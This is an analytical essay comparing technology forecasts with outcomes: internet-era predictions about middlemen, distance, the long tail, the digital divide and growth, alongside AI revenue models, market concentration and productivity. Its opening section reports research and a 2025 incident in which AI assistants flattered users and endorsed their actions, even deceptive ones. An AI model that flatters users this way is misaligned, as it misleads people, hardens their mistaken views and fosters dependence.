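Chatbots had a similar problem before they carried any advertisements. Developers train them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they seemed to want to hear. In the human ratings behind this sort of training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

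In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. It later explained that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good and users in a small test seemed to like it.

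The effects on users can outlast the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

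That last result gives any company that wants people to come back a reason to keep some flattery, whether it sells advertisements or subscriptions. ChatGPT had no advertisements in April 2025, so advertisers can't have caused that episode. Its cause looks more like the one in the two-post example, where the service measures people's immediate reactions and uses them in place of what they would value later. Advertising makes that mistake more tempting, but a company without advertisements can still make it. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because users complained and joked about it, but Twitter's users had no comparable way to see what the ranking had done to their feeds.

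### What the AI forecasts say about revenue

The five essays say little about how a service's revenue model affects the way it treats its users. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many customers as possible, and so will not keep it for the rich. That is a reason to expect the AI tutor to be cheap, but not to expect it to teach well, and he doesn't say who would pay for it. If parents pay by the month, the company needs to keep the child, or at least the parents, pleased. If a school district pays, the company needs better test scores. If advertisers pay, it needs the child to stay on the screen. The tutor would be different in each case, and only some versions would tell a child that her essay is bad.

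"The Intelligence Age" discusses the cost of computing power but not where the revenue will come from. "The Gentle Singularity" comes closest to addressing revenue when Altman calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling and do it by overriding their long-term preferences. This fairly describes engagement ranking, but he treats it as the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term. He doesn't mention that the companies behind the feeds made money from the scrolling, and his own company announced a test of advertisements seven months after the essay.

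In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI coach that studies a person's interactions and helps them become the best version of themselves. Such a coach would need to say unwelcome things, and he doesn't discuss what sort of customer would keep paying to hear them. He says more about money in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he warns that AI is so profitable that it will be very hard to impose any restraint on it, and lists AI companies among the possible abusers of the technology. But that warning is about how much money there is, and he gives much less space to what a company must do each month to earn it.

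His company answered part of that question in February 2026, when Anthropic announced in "Claude is a space to think" that its chatbot would carry no advertisements, because the company earns its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping, and an assistant with advertisers has to consider whether this is a chance to sell something as well as look for the cause. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it had an interest in making this comparison with ad-supported assistants, and it left open the possibility of changing the policy later.

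There is a good case that business customers give AI companies better incentives than advertisers do. A company that uses a model to write software or check invoices loses money when the model is wrong, and gains nothing when it flatters. The company can measure how often the model makes mistakes, test another on the same work, and switch. Because AI companies often sell businesses much the same model that the public uses, the public should also get some of the accuracy that businesses pay for.

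When a business pays for a model, the person talking to it is often someone else, whose interests may differ. An insurer that buys a chatbot to handle claims might be pleased with one that persuades people to accept less than they are owed. A company that runs an advertising-funded app might want a model that keeps its users talking. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle how much this matters, in which the same model serves similar people under different revenue models for long enough to see whether its answers change.

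## Who would gain: middlemen, distance and market concentration

Advertising paid for many free services, and much of the money went to a few very large companies. Most of the hopeful forecasters of the 1990s had expected the gains to spread widely, because the internet was making it cheap to publish, sell and work at a distance. Bill Gates expected middlemen to dwindle, and Frances Cairncross expected distance to stop mattering. Chris Anderson, writing in 2004, expected obscure products to gain sales relative to hits. Nicholas Negroponte expected access to the technology to depend more on age than on wealth. All four correctly predicted that some cost would fall, but they were worse at predicting who would benefit most.

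### Gates and the middlemen

Gates, then running Microsoft, called a chapter of his 1995 book *The Road Ahead* "Friction-Free Capitalism". Friction means the effort and expense of a trade beyond the price of the goods, such as the work of finding a seller and comparing prices. In a passage that Elon University collected, Gates wrote that the buyer and the seller would often be the only humans involved in a sale. A shopper would tell a computer to find the best price from any acceptable source, or to "haggle" with the sellers' computers.

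Economists call the removal of middlemen between producers and buyers disintermediation. A 1996 Los Angeles Times column, *‘Friction-Free’ Economy Rhetoric Holds a Time Bomb*, described a 2025 in which Americans would get their favorite sitcom directly from the people who made it and might buy a refrigerator from a manufacturer in northwest China. The columnist worried mainly about what the middlemen would do for a living. Gates was more cautious about the timing than about who would gain. In passages recorded by Elon University, he said it would take "many years" before there were significantly fewer middlemen, but wrote that "consumers everywhere will enjoy the benefits."

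Gates's argument depended on easy search. If shoppers can compare every shop without effort, a shop that charges more than its cheapest rival should lose the sale, and prices for identical goods should converge. Brynjolfsson and Smith (2000), in *Frictionless Commerce?*, tested this on books and CDs, which are the same wherever one buys them. They collected more than 8,500 prices from 41 online and conventional shops between February 1998 and May 1999. Online prices were 9 to 16 percent lower, depending on whether one counts taxes, shipping and the cost of a trip to the shop. Online shops also changed their prices in much smaller steps, sometimes by a single cent. Gates was right about both the level of prices and how easily shops could adjust them.

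But prices did not converge. Online shops' prices for the same book differed by an average of 33 percent, and for the same CD by 25 percent. The cheapest shops didn't win the most customers either. According to INFORMS's *Internet Brand Leaders Dominate Low Price Competitors, MIT Study Shows*, Amazon led online book sales by a wide margin, although three of the eight booksellers in the study were cheaper on average, one by $1.60 a book. Books.com was cheaper than Amazon 99 percent of the time.

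Brynjolfsson and Smith suggest that many shoppers knew only one or two online shops, and that they paid extra for a name they trusted. This need not be irrational. If a shopper thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an unknown website will take her $20 and send nothing, the risk costs her $2 on average, so a saving of $1.60 isn't worth it. The internet had made it very easy to check a price, but it was still hard to check whether a stranger was honest, which gave large, well-known companies an advantage.

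Gates had also called the network itself "the universal middleman". In practice, companies took that role. Americans can indeed buy goods from a Chinese factory, but they often do so through Amazon or one of its rivals, and they get their sitcoms from streaming services. Some disintermediation did occur, as when travel agents and video shops lost most of their trade, but more often a new middleman replaced several old ones.

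The new middleman can be harder to avoid. The American Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging among other things that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. If that is true, the universal middleman has been hindering the price competition that Gates expected from it. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the case is still awaiting trial. ILSR (2026), a group that campaigns for small businesses, argues that Amazon has become the "single gatekeeper" of online markets and that its practices have become worse since the complaint. ILSR is an advocate in this dispute, but there is little doubt that sellers depend on Amazon.

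### How a small lead becomes dominance

A service has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people join. It has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it grows. Either can turn a small lead into a large one, and an online marketplace has both.

Suppose two marketplaces, A and B, are equally good, but A has 55 percent of both the buyers and the sellers, and B has the rest. A sale needs a buyer and a seller in the same place, so A offers 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible pairings for every 45 × 45 = 2,025 on B. If buyers and sellers choose again each year in proportion to these pairings, A's share next year will be 3,025 ÷ 5,050, or about 60 percent. Suppose also that people place 10 million orders a year in total, and that each marketplace spends $20 million a year on software and warehouses whatever its size, plus $5 to handle each order.

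| Year | A's share of orders | A's cost per order | B's share of orders | B's cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | $8.64 | 45% | $9.44 |
| 1 | 60% | $8.34 | 40% | $9.99 |
| 2 | 69% | $7.90 | 31% | $11.46 |
| 3 | 83% | $7.40 | 17% | $16.96 |
| 4 | 96% | $7.08 | 4% | $56.59 |

By the fourth year, B would lose nearly $50 on every order if it set its price at A's cost per order. A gained this advantage only because it started slightly bigger, without ever being the better marketplace or having to cheat.

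The result depends on how strongly people respond to size. If buyers and sellers divided themselves in proportion to last year's shares, the split would stay at 55 and 45. The lead also stops growing if sellers list on both marketplaces, or if some buyers want something that A doesn't offer. Real markets therefore often stop well short of 96 percent. eMarketer's *Amazon's Share of US Marketplace Ecommerce Peaked in 2022* (2025) forecast that Amazon would handle 63.3 percent of American marketplace sales in 2026. That would be slightly below Amazon's peak, but the market would still be far from having no middlemen.

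### Cairncross and the death of distance

Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, published *The Death of Distance* in 1997, starting from the price of a phone call. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper summary of the book, she wrote that British Telecom had charged £3.30 for three minutes from London to New York in 1986 and now charged less than 63 pence at weekends. Carrying the call cost less than an American cent a minute. If distance no longer affected the price of communication, she argued, companies could send any work done with a keyboard and a screen to wherever it was cheapest. A firm in Barbados was already processing claims for American insurers, and companies in Bangalore were repairing Californian software overnight.

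She also expected starting a business to become much cheaper wherever the obstacle had been the cost of finding or distributing information. The poorest countries had the least information, so they had the most to gain. "In time, that inequality will go," she wrote, and she thought its end would be the most powerful force for economic development the world had ever seen.

The economist Richard Layard raised the main objection as early as 1999, in *The big picture*, his review of the book. The telephone made the skyscraper possible, he wrote, though people might have expected it to scatter offices across the country. Before the telephone, messenger boys carried messages, and a tall building would have needed too many lifts for them. Cheap communication makes it easier to leave the center of a city, but it also makes the center more productive.

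Layard had a similar doubt about small companies. Cairncross had written of "more minnows, and more giants" and stressed the minnows. Layard put more weight on the giants, because a global market gives a global brand so much more to win. He pointed out that customers find it hard to judge an accountant's work, so they choose a well-known firm, and only five big ones were left. Online book buyers also tended to choose well-known names.

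Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, tested whether the gains went to remote places by comparing business investment in the internet with wage growth in American counties between 1995 and 2000. They looked at advanced systems, such as those a company uses to deal with distant suppliers and customers, and excluded email and ordinary browsing. If the internet was making distance matter less, these systems should have helped isolated counties most.

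Only 163 of about 3,000 counties showed a strong link between business investment in the internet and wages. All 163 had more than 150,000 people and had been in the top quarter of counties for income, education and the share of firms that relied heavily on computers. Wages rose by 28 percent there and by 20 percent elsewhere, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012). Forman and colleagues attribute more than half of the difference to the internet. In the other counties, wages did not grow faster where businesses invested more.

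Rich counties might have pulled ahead anyway in a boom. To try to rule this out, the researchers controlled for each county's starting income, population and education, and used differences in the cost of getting connected to separate the internet's effect from that of general prosperity. They also found that the link between the internet and wages in the 163 counties began in 1996, after businesses had started to go online. This evidence makes a causal explanation fairly plausible. But the study ends in 2000 and uses average wages, so it doesn't show whether the other counties caught up later or which workers within a county gained.

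The 2012 version of *The Internet and Local Wages* concludes, "The internet is widespread, but the economic payoffs are not." Basic access had spread even to thinly populated places. The paper's explanation for the uneven payoffs is that advanced systems needed skilled people to install and run them. As computing got cheaper, companies wanted more of those people, most of whom already lived in big, prosperous cities. Companies there also had older computers that they could connect to the new network.

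This counts against a popular version of the forecast more than against Cairncross. Layard's list of her predictions includes less inequality between countries but more within them, and the evidence from American counties concerns inequality within a country. Inequality between countries has fallen since the 1990s, mostly because China and India grew quickly. Nobody has established how much of that growth came from the internet, but India's software industry, which Cairncross noticed when it was small, now employs several million people.

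Distance has remained more important in the trade of goods. Jacks (2009), in *Revisiting the death of distance*, wrote that the effect she forecast was difficult to detect in trade data. He quoted economists who had found that the effect of distance on trade was not diminishing, though they published in 1995, too early to tell us much about the internet. The prediction about remote work was better, but it took a long time to come true. Remote work stayed uncommon for more than twenty years after the book, then became ordinary for office workers during the pandemic. A forecaster who looked only at whether the technology worked would have expected it much sooner.

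### Anderson and the long tail

In his October 2004 article *The Long Tail*, Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, forecast that the entertainment industry's future lay in "millions of niche markets" and not in a few megahits. The title refers to a chart of sales from the most popular product to the least, which has a narrow, high head and a long, low tail. Anderson expected the tail to matter about as much as the head.

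Anderson's argument was about the cost of physical space. A record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to cover the rent on the half inch of shelf it took up, and a cinema needed about 1,500 people over two weeks to justify showing a film. Those customers had to live nearby, so a film with half a million scattered admirers might not be shown anywhere. Websites don't have these limits, and Anderson thought that once people could find obscure things, they would discover that their tastes were less mainstream than they had believed.

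He was right that people wanted more than the shops offered. A typical bookshop stocked 40,000 to 100,000 titles, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *From Niches to Riches* reports that 30 to 40 percent of Amazon's sales were of books that such a shop wouldn't normally carry. The researchers valued the benefit to readers at more than $1 billion a year.

But cheap distribution also helps hits, and the tools that help people find obscure things can create new ones. Anderson's own opening example in Wired's *The Long Tail* (2004) shows this. *Touching the Void*, a forgotten book about a climbing accident, began to sell again when Amazon's software recommended it to readers of a newer bestseller, *Into Thin Air*. They liked it and wrote glowing reviews, which led to more sales and more recommendations in what Anderson calls a "positive feedback loop". The book then spent 14 weeks on the *New York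 Times* bestseller list and outsold *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. A reader in 2004 could have drawn the opposite lesson, that recommendations would turn a few obscure books into huge hits.

Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested the long tail theory in 2008. *The Long Tail Tale*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that she used data on more than 32 million plays on Rhapsody, an early music service. The top 10 percent of titles had 78 percent of the plays and the top 1 percent had 32 percent, according to CBS News. Elberse argued that obscure products mostly attract heavy users, who also buy hits, while people who buy little mostly choose hits.

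Anderson replied, and part of the disagreement was about how to define the head, the best-selling part of the catalogue. One percent of a million songs is 10,000 songs, as many as a small record shop might stock. Both sides could be right about the same numbers, because if the head is whatever fits in a shop, the tail can grow while the top 1 percent of a growing catalogue keeps its share of sales.

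Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million recordings on the world's streaming services. An average of 106,000 new recordings were added each day in 2025, 96 percent of these from outside the major record companies' distributors. Cairncross had cited a musician who recorded a number-one single on an old computer in his bedroom, and she was right that many more people would be able to try the same thing.

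About 88 percent of those recordings had 1,000 streams or fewer in the year. Together they had at most about 48 billion of the year's 5.1 trillion streams, or less than 1 percent, counting each recording at the top of its band in Luminate's table. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no royalties on a recording with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Almost half of all streams went to the 541,000 recordings, 0.2 percent of the catalogue, that had between 1 million and 50 million streams each. At a dozen songs an album, those would fill about 45,000 albums, many more than an ordinary shop could hold. Listeners got a much wider choice, as Anderson had expected, but most of the people who supplied it earned almost nothing.

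### Negroponte and the digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people who can use digital technology and people who can't. In a 1995 *Wired* column excerpted in Elon University's collection, Negroponte wrote that this divide between haves and have-nots would be "less concerned with race or wealth" and more, "if anything", with age. He expected developing countries to leapfrog the rich world's telephone systems and become "more wired (and wireless)". He noted that more than half of all Mexicans were under 20 and asked whether Germany or Mexico would benefit first from being digital.

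He was relying on young people's ease with computers and on the falling price of machines. In another column that Elon University collected, he wrote that a $2,000 computer had more power than MIT's central computer had had when he was a student, and so "being big does not matter." But in 1995, $2,000 was several years' income for many people in the poorest countries. A computer also needed electricity and a phone line, and telephone companies build first where customers can pay. Gates had avoided this difficulty by writing, as Elon University records, that the information highway would be affordable "almost by definition", since an expensive one would be a private road, but defining it as affordable did not lower its price.

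In November 2026 ITU reported that 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Worldwide, 86 percent of people aged 15 to 24 were online, compared with 74 percent of everyone else. The gap between high-income and low-income countries was 61 percentage points, about five times the 12-point gap between young people and everyone else.

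The comparison is somewhat unfair to Negroponte. Poor countries have young populations, so many of the world's young people live where few people of any age are online. This makes the worldwide age gap look smaller than it is within a typical country. The comparison also counts children under 15 as part of "everyone else". In rich countries, where almost anyone can afford a connection, people who stay offline tend to be old. Negroponte's forecast describes Germany fairly well but fails for the world as a whole. Germany also got online well before Mexico.

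He was partly right about leapfrogging. Hundreds of millions of people got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline, and Kenyans have been sending money by phone since 2007, when many had no bank account. ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population is within reach of at least a 3G network. Yet only 57 percent of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the typical least developed country, against a worldwide median of 1.2 percent. While poorer countries catch up with older technology, rich ones are moving to the newest networks, which cover 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. Subscribers in high-income countries also use about six times as much mobile data as those in low-income ones.

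Negroponte foresaw that some people would lose. In the epilogue to *Being Digital*, he wrote that "an entire sector of the population will be or feel disenfranchised," but he didn't say that most of these people would be poor.

### Lower costs and equal shares

All four forecasts inferred from lower costs that the gains would be shared more equally. When something costs less, we can expect more of it, but we can't infer how people will divide the gains, because the cost also falls for large companies and rich cities, which may be better placed to benefit. When one thing becomes cheap, people who own whatever is still scarce can charge more for it. For example, easy price comparison made trust valuable, and cheap computing raised the pay of people who could install it.

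Who gains from the internet also depends on whether we count what users get or what suppliers earn. A student in Lagos who can search the Web for free has gained a great deal, but the value of that gain doesn't appear in anyone's revenue. Measured by what users get, the internet's benefits are widespread, at least among people who are online. Forecasters in the 1990s often had these benefits in mind when they wrote about consumers, but then wrote about small businesses and poor countries as though income would spread as widely.

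### Who uses AI

AI has become cheaper even faster than phone calls did. Stanford University's AI Index calculated in 2025 that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT had fallen about 280-fold in two years. If a lower price were enough to even out use, gaps in AI use should be narrowing.

Researchers at Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the "Global North", broadly the rich countries, used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14 percent in the rest of the world. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. In September 2025 Anthropic published figures for its chatbot, Claude, that compare each country's share of use with its share of working-age people. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of working-age people, and India's was about a quarter. Claude is only one product, and Anthropic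 doesn't offer it in China, so these figures are weak evidence of AI use as a whole.

That same month, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This and Microsoft's finding can both be true, because the gap in use can widen even while use grows faster in poor countries. If use doubles from 2 to 4 percent in a poor country and rises from 40 to 50 percent in a rich one, the poor country's growth rate is four times as high, but the gap widens from 38 to 46 percentage points. OpenAI's researchers also found that people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages, so Negroponte's point about age may apply to chatbots among people who have access to them. In low-income countries, two-thirds of the population lack that access because they aren't online. ITU expects connectivity, its price and people's digital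 skills to determine who benefits from AI.

The county study suggests that AI will bring the largest gains where skilled people and well-equipped companies already are. One good reason to think AI might be different is that a chatbot can supply some expertise itself, whereas the business internet needed experts to run it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to about 5,000 customer-service workers. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by about a third among the newest and least skilled workers, while the most experienced gained little. But the study covered only one company, which had already bought the system, and higher output doesn't determine whether the worker, the employer or the software firm keeps the money.

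### Models, chips and capital

A company that trains a leading AI model pays an enormous fixed cost before it sells anything, so economies of scale are strong. Network effects look weaker than in a marketplace, because a chatbot's answers don't get much better when a neighbor uses it too. Businesses can also often switch models by changing a few lines of code. If this is right, we should expect a few large suppliers and no permanent leader.

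Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 percent of what companies paid for access to language models in 2025. OpenAI's share had fallen from half to 27 percent in two years, which could hardly have happened to marketplace A. Chatbots for the public may keep their users more easily, because they store a person's past conversations and work with other products from the same company.

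There is less competition among the companies that supply AI hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Training a rival AI model also takes far more computing power than a $2,000 computer has. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China 15 percent, though the survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Companies owned 80 percent of the computing power surveyed, up from 40 percent in 2019. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, nearly twelve times as much as into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's AI Index.

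Open-weight models are the main force against market concentration. Their developers publish the trained model's numerical settings, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt it without asking permission. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A gap that small limits what the leading companies can charge, because customers who find the price too high can switch to a slightly less capable open model and pay only for the computing. Microsoft's researchers estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot built on an open model, two to four times as much as people in other regions.

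This protection has limits. The largest open models need expensive machines, so most people still reach them through a company's servers. Menlo estimates that open models handled only 11 percent of American businesses' use of language models in 2025, down from the year before. Open models also depend on some company spending large sums to train them and then giving them away, which it could stop doing.

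AI has also revived Gates's forecast that computers would haggle. Several companies now offer shopping agents, programs that search for goods and buy them on a person's behalf. In November 2025 Amazon sued one of these companies, Perplexity, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. If agents are allowed to shop on any site, they could weaken Amazon's position as a middleman. Shoppers would then depend on whoever runs the agent, and would need to know whether commissions paid to its owner affected what it bought for them.

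### How the AI essays expect the gains to be shared

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argues that AI will spread widely because companies can profit by selling to a mass market. He also wants open models to spread freely and governments not to shield big firms from competition. This is a sensible explanation of why many people will be able to use AI, but it doesn't adequately answer the fear of inequality, as he means it to. Amazon also became dominant by selling to everyone, and customers' access to a product is a poor guide to who earns the income from it.

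Altman comes closer to the old mistake. In "The Intelligence Age" he goes from cheaper computing to shared prosperity without explaining how one would lead to the other. In "The Gentle Singularity" he expects intelligence "too cheap to meter" and suggests that a much richer world could consider policies out of reach today, but he doesn't choose one to bring about the wide sharing he wants.

Amodei is more willing to separate the size of the gains from their distribution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he is optimistic that new medicines will reach poor countries quickly, and cites past vaccination campaigns, in which governments and charities paid for people who couldn't. He is less sure that AI will make those countries rich, and says that companies and governments will have to work at it. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of private fortunes larger than those of the Gilded Age. His remedies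 include progressive taxation and large gifts from people who become rich from AI. A tax could change how the gains are shared, but a legislature would have to pass it, and Amodei expects the owners of these fortunes to use them to buy political influence.

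## How large and how fast: forecasts of growth, jobs and scientific progress

Forecasters have often been wrong about how large the gains from a technology would be and how soon they would come. The best-known case from the internet years is "The Long Boom", the *Wired* cover story of July 1997 by Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine. The cover promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. Unusually for the period, Schwartz and Leyden also gave a number, writing that sustained growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years.

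### Doubling every dozen years

An economy that doubles in 12 years grows by about 5.9 percent a year. World output, adjusted for inflation, rose from $43.5 trillion in 1997 to $82.7 trillion in 2020, according to the World Bank figures in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*. That is growth of 2.8 percent a year, which doubles output in about 25 years. At 5.9 percent a year, output in 2020 would have been about $164 trillion, roughly twice the actual figure.

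The pandemic lowers the average for a period ending in 2020, but ending in 2019 raises the growth rate only to 3.1 percent. Growth is faster in the International Monetary Fund's series, which gives more weight to poorer countries. It averaged 3.4 percent a year from 1998 to 2020, according to DBnomics' *World*, which means doubling in about 21 years.

Extrapolating from past growth would have produced a much better forecast than *Wired*'s. The world economy grew by 3.0 percent a year in the 23 years before 1997. A forecast that assumed the same rate afterward would have put the size of the economy about 1 percent too low in 2019 and 5 percent too high in 2020.

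Schwartz and Leyden did say "eventually", and a skeptic posting as valis on the nettime mailing list in 1998 took them to mean a doubling every decade or so from about 2005. But in its best 12-year stretch between 1997 and 2020, from 1998 to 2010, the world economy grew by 45 percent. Their 1999 book with Joel Hyatt based its vision on sustainable growth of between 4 and 6 percent, according to a Knowledge at Wharton review that found the vision "both compelling and achievable". By the World Bank's figures, annual world growth reached 4 percent in six of the next 21 years and never reached 5.

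*The Long Boom* did better on technology. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, credits it with expecting videophones to catch on around 2005, and notes that Intel built a chip with a billion transistors five years before the forecast date. But it wrongly expected electric cars to end the age of oil in 2008, when the price of oil hit a record, and people to land on Mars by 2020.

### Ten spoilers and a defense

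Beside the article, Schwartz and Leyden printed a list of ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short:

1. The United States and China enter a new cold war.
2. New technologies fail to bring the expected gains in productivity.
3. Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe.
4. European integration grinds to a halt.
5. Climate change disrupts the food supply.
6. Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear.
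7. Pollution causes a dramatic increase in cancer.
8. Energy prices go through the roof.
9. An uncontrollable plague kills upward of 200 million people.
10. A social and cultural backlash stops progress.

The list circulated on Twitter in 2021, and so many people found it uncanny that the fact-checking site Snopes looked into it and confirmed that it was genuine, in *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*. In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, Kottke counts seven of its ten items as having happened, and Dunn calls the list "spookily accurate".

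These readers are too generous. Gloomy forecasts are as easy to fit to later events as cheerful ones. COVID-19 killed at most a few tens of millions of people, far fewer than the 200 million in the forecast, a number Dunn's summary leaves out. The European Union admitted eleven formerly communist countries after 1997, which is hard to call a halt, although Britain later left.

Leyden defended the article in a 2022 essay, "The Great Progression". He wrote that all ten spoilers had appeared "in some form" but had not stopped the main story, which had "pretty much played out by 2020." Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion. China's economy had grown from less than $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and 800 million of its people had left extreme poverty. The Dow Jones index of American shares had risen from 5,000 to 30,000. He admitted that he and Schwartz had been wrong about Mars and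 had expected more progress on climate change than had occurred.

His best point is about China. The escape of so many people from extreme poverty is one of the largest improvements in human welfare on record, and in 1997 it was reasonable to doubt that it would continue. The count of 800 million starts around 1980, though, so many of them had escaped before the article appeared. Schwartz and Leyden had written that the underdeveloped economies would benefit most, and several very large ones did grow faster than the rich countries. His point about shares is weaker, because he starts in 1995 and the Dow was already at about 7,700 by July 1997.

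The main reply comes from *The Curse of the Long Boom* by Karpf, an academic who has been rereading *Wired*'s back issues. Karpf thinks the purpose of a prediction is to tell us what to be surprised by. A forecaster who reinterprets every old prediction as a success is never surprised, and so never learns anything. Karpf also doesn't accept that calling the article a scenario excuses it, and describes this kind of scenario as a prediction in a "fake mustache and jaunty hat."

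He isn't entirely fair to the article. One passage he finds hard to read today forecast that by about 2000 American tax revenue would swell and solve the deficit, and the federal government did run a surplus from 1998 to 2001. But he is right about the retrofitting. In the defense he quotes, Leyden mentions Apple, China and the Dow but not world economic growth, for which Leyden and Schwartz had given a rate. The ten spoilers also protect the article whatever happens. If the boom had failed, Leyden could have blamed them, and since he thinks it succeeded, they make its success look more impressive.

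Leyden has forecast another boom, from 2025 to 2050, which he calls a "Long Boom Squared". It depends on AI, clean energy and bioengineering, and he gives a new list of spoilers that could prevent it. If he had started with the missing growth, he might have asked why so much new technology did so little to raise it. He also wrote in 2022 that American politics had tipped toward progressivism, two years before Donald Trump won the presidency again.

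### Why productivity gains come late

An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Schwartz and Leyden expected computers to quickly raise output per hour, which is called labor productivity. Economists already had reason to doubt this. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

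The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners built upward and crowded the machines together to keep them near the shaft. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was, so they gained little beyond some savings on coal.

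The large gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine. They could then spread the factory over a single floor, arrange equipment in the order of the work, and let each worker start and stop his own machine. According to History News Network, workers who made more decisions also needed more training and different contracts. Growth in manufacturing productivity rose to more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity went on sale. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* attributes this surge to a new way of running factories built around electric power.

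Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) add in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this kind of reorganization distorts productivity statistics while it is under way. Suppose a company's 100 workers handle 1,000 orders a week. The company buys new software and takes ten workers off orders to redesign the business around it, so weekly orders drop to 900. After two years the new system is ready, and the same 100 workers handle 1,200. Statisticians count the software as an investment but mostly don't count the redesign, so they see productivity fall by 10 percent and then rise by a third. If they had counted the redesign as output worth 100 orders a week, they would have seen no fall and then a rise of a fifth. On a chart, measured productivity dips before it climbs, roughly like a J.

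American productivity growth fits this account for a while:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1995 | about 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995 to 2004 | about 3% | 23 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 33 |

The last two rows come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026), which also gives an average of 2.1 percent since 1947.

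Productivity growth doubled eight years after Solow's remark, as the lag theory predicts. Economists credit much of the surge to rapid improvement in computers and to the businesses that used them well, such as big retailers. But the surge lasted only about nine years and ended before most of the world was online. Smartphones, social networks and cloud computing all spread while productivity was growing slowly.

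Unmeasured reorganization doesn't explain much of that slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that American productivity, if properly counted, would have been 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. They use a broader measure of productivity, output per unit of labor and capital together. By their count, productivity grew about 4 percent more over those 13 years than the official figures show, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

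The lag is also a dangerous idea for a forecaster, because it can excuse any disappointing result. A forecast of gains "after a lag" can never be proved wrong unless it specifies how long the lag will be. The gains from electricity took about forty years to arrive, and those from the microprocessor, which Intel first sold in 1971, took 24.

### Krugman and the fax machine

The economist Paul Krugman made the opposite mistake in June 1998, when he forecast in the technology magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. By about 2005, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He also expected the number of jobs for computer specialists to start falling and the phrase "information economy" to sound silly within ten years.

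Krugman later said he had written this for a *New York Times Magazine* anniversary issue, in a playful piece set in 2098, but Snopes traced it to *Red Herring*. When Snopes asked him, he admitted the mistake and said he had only meant to provoke. In a 2014 interview, he said he had greatly underestimated the economic impact of information technology and had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom of the 1990s. That boom was about three years old when he wrote the article.

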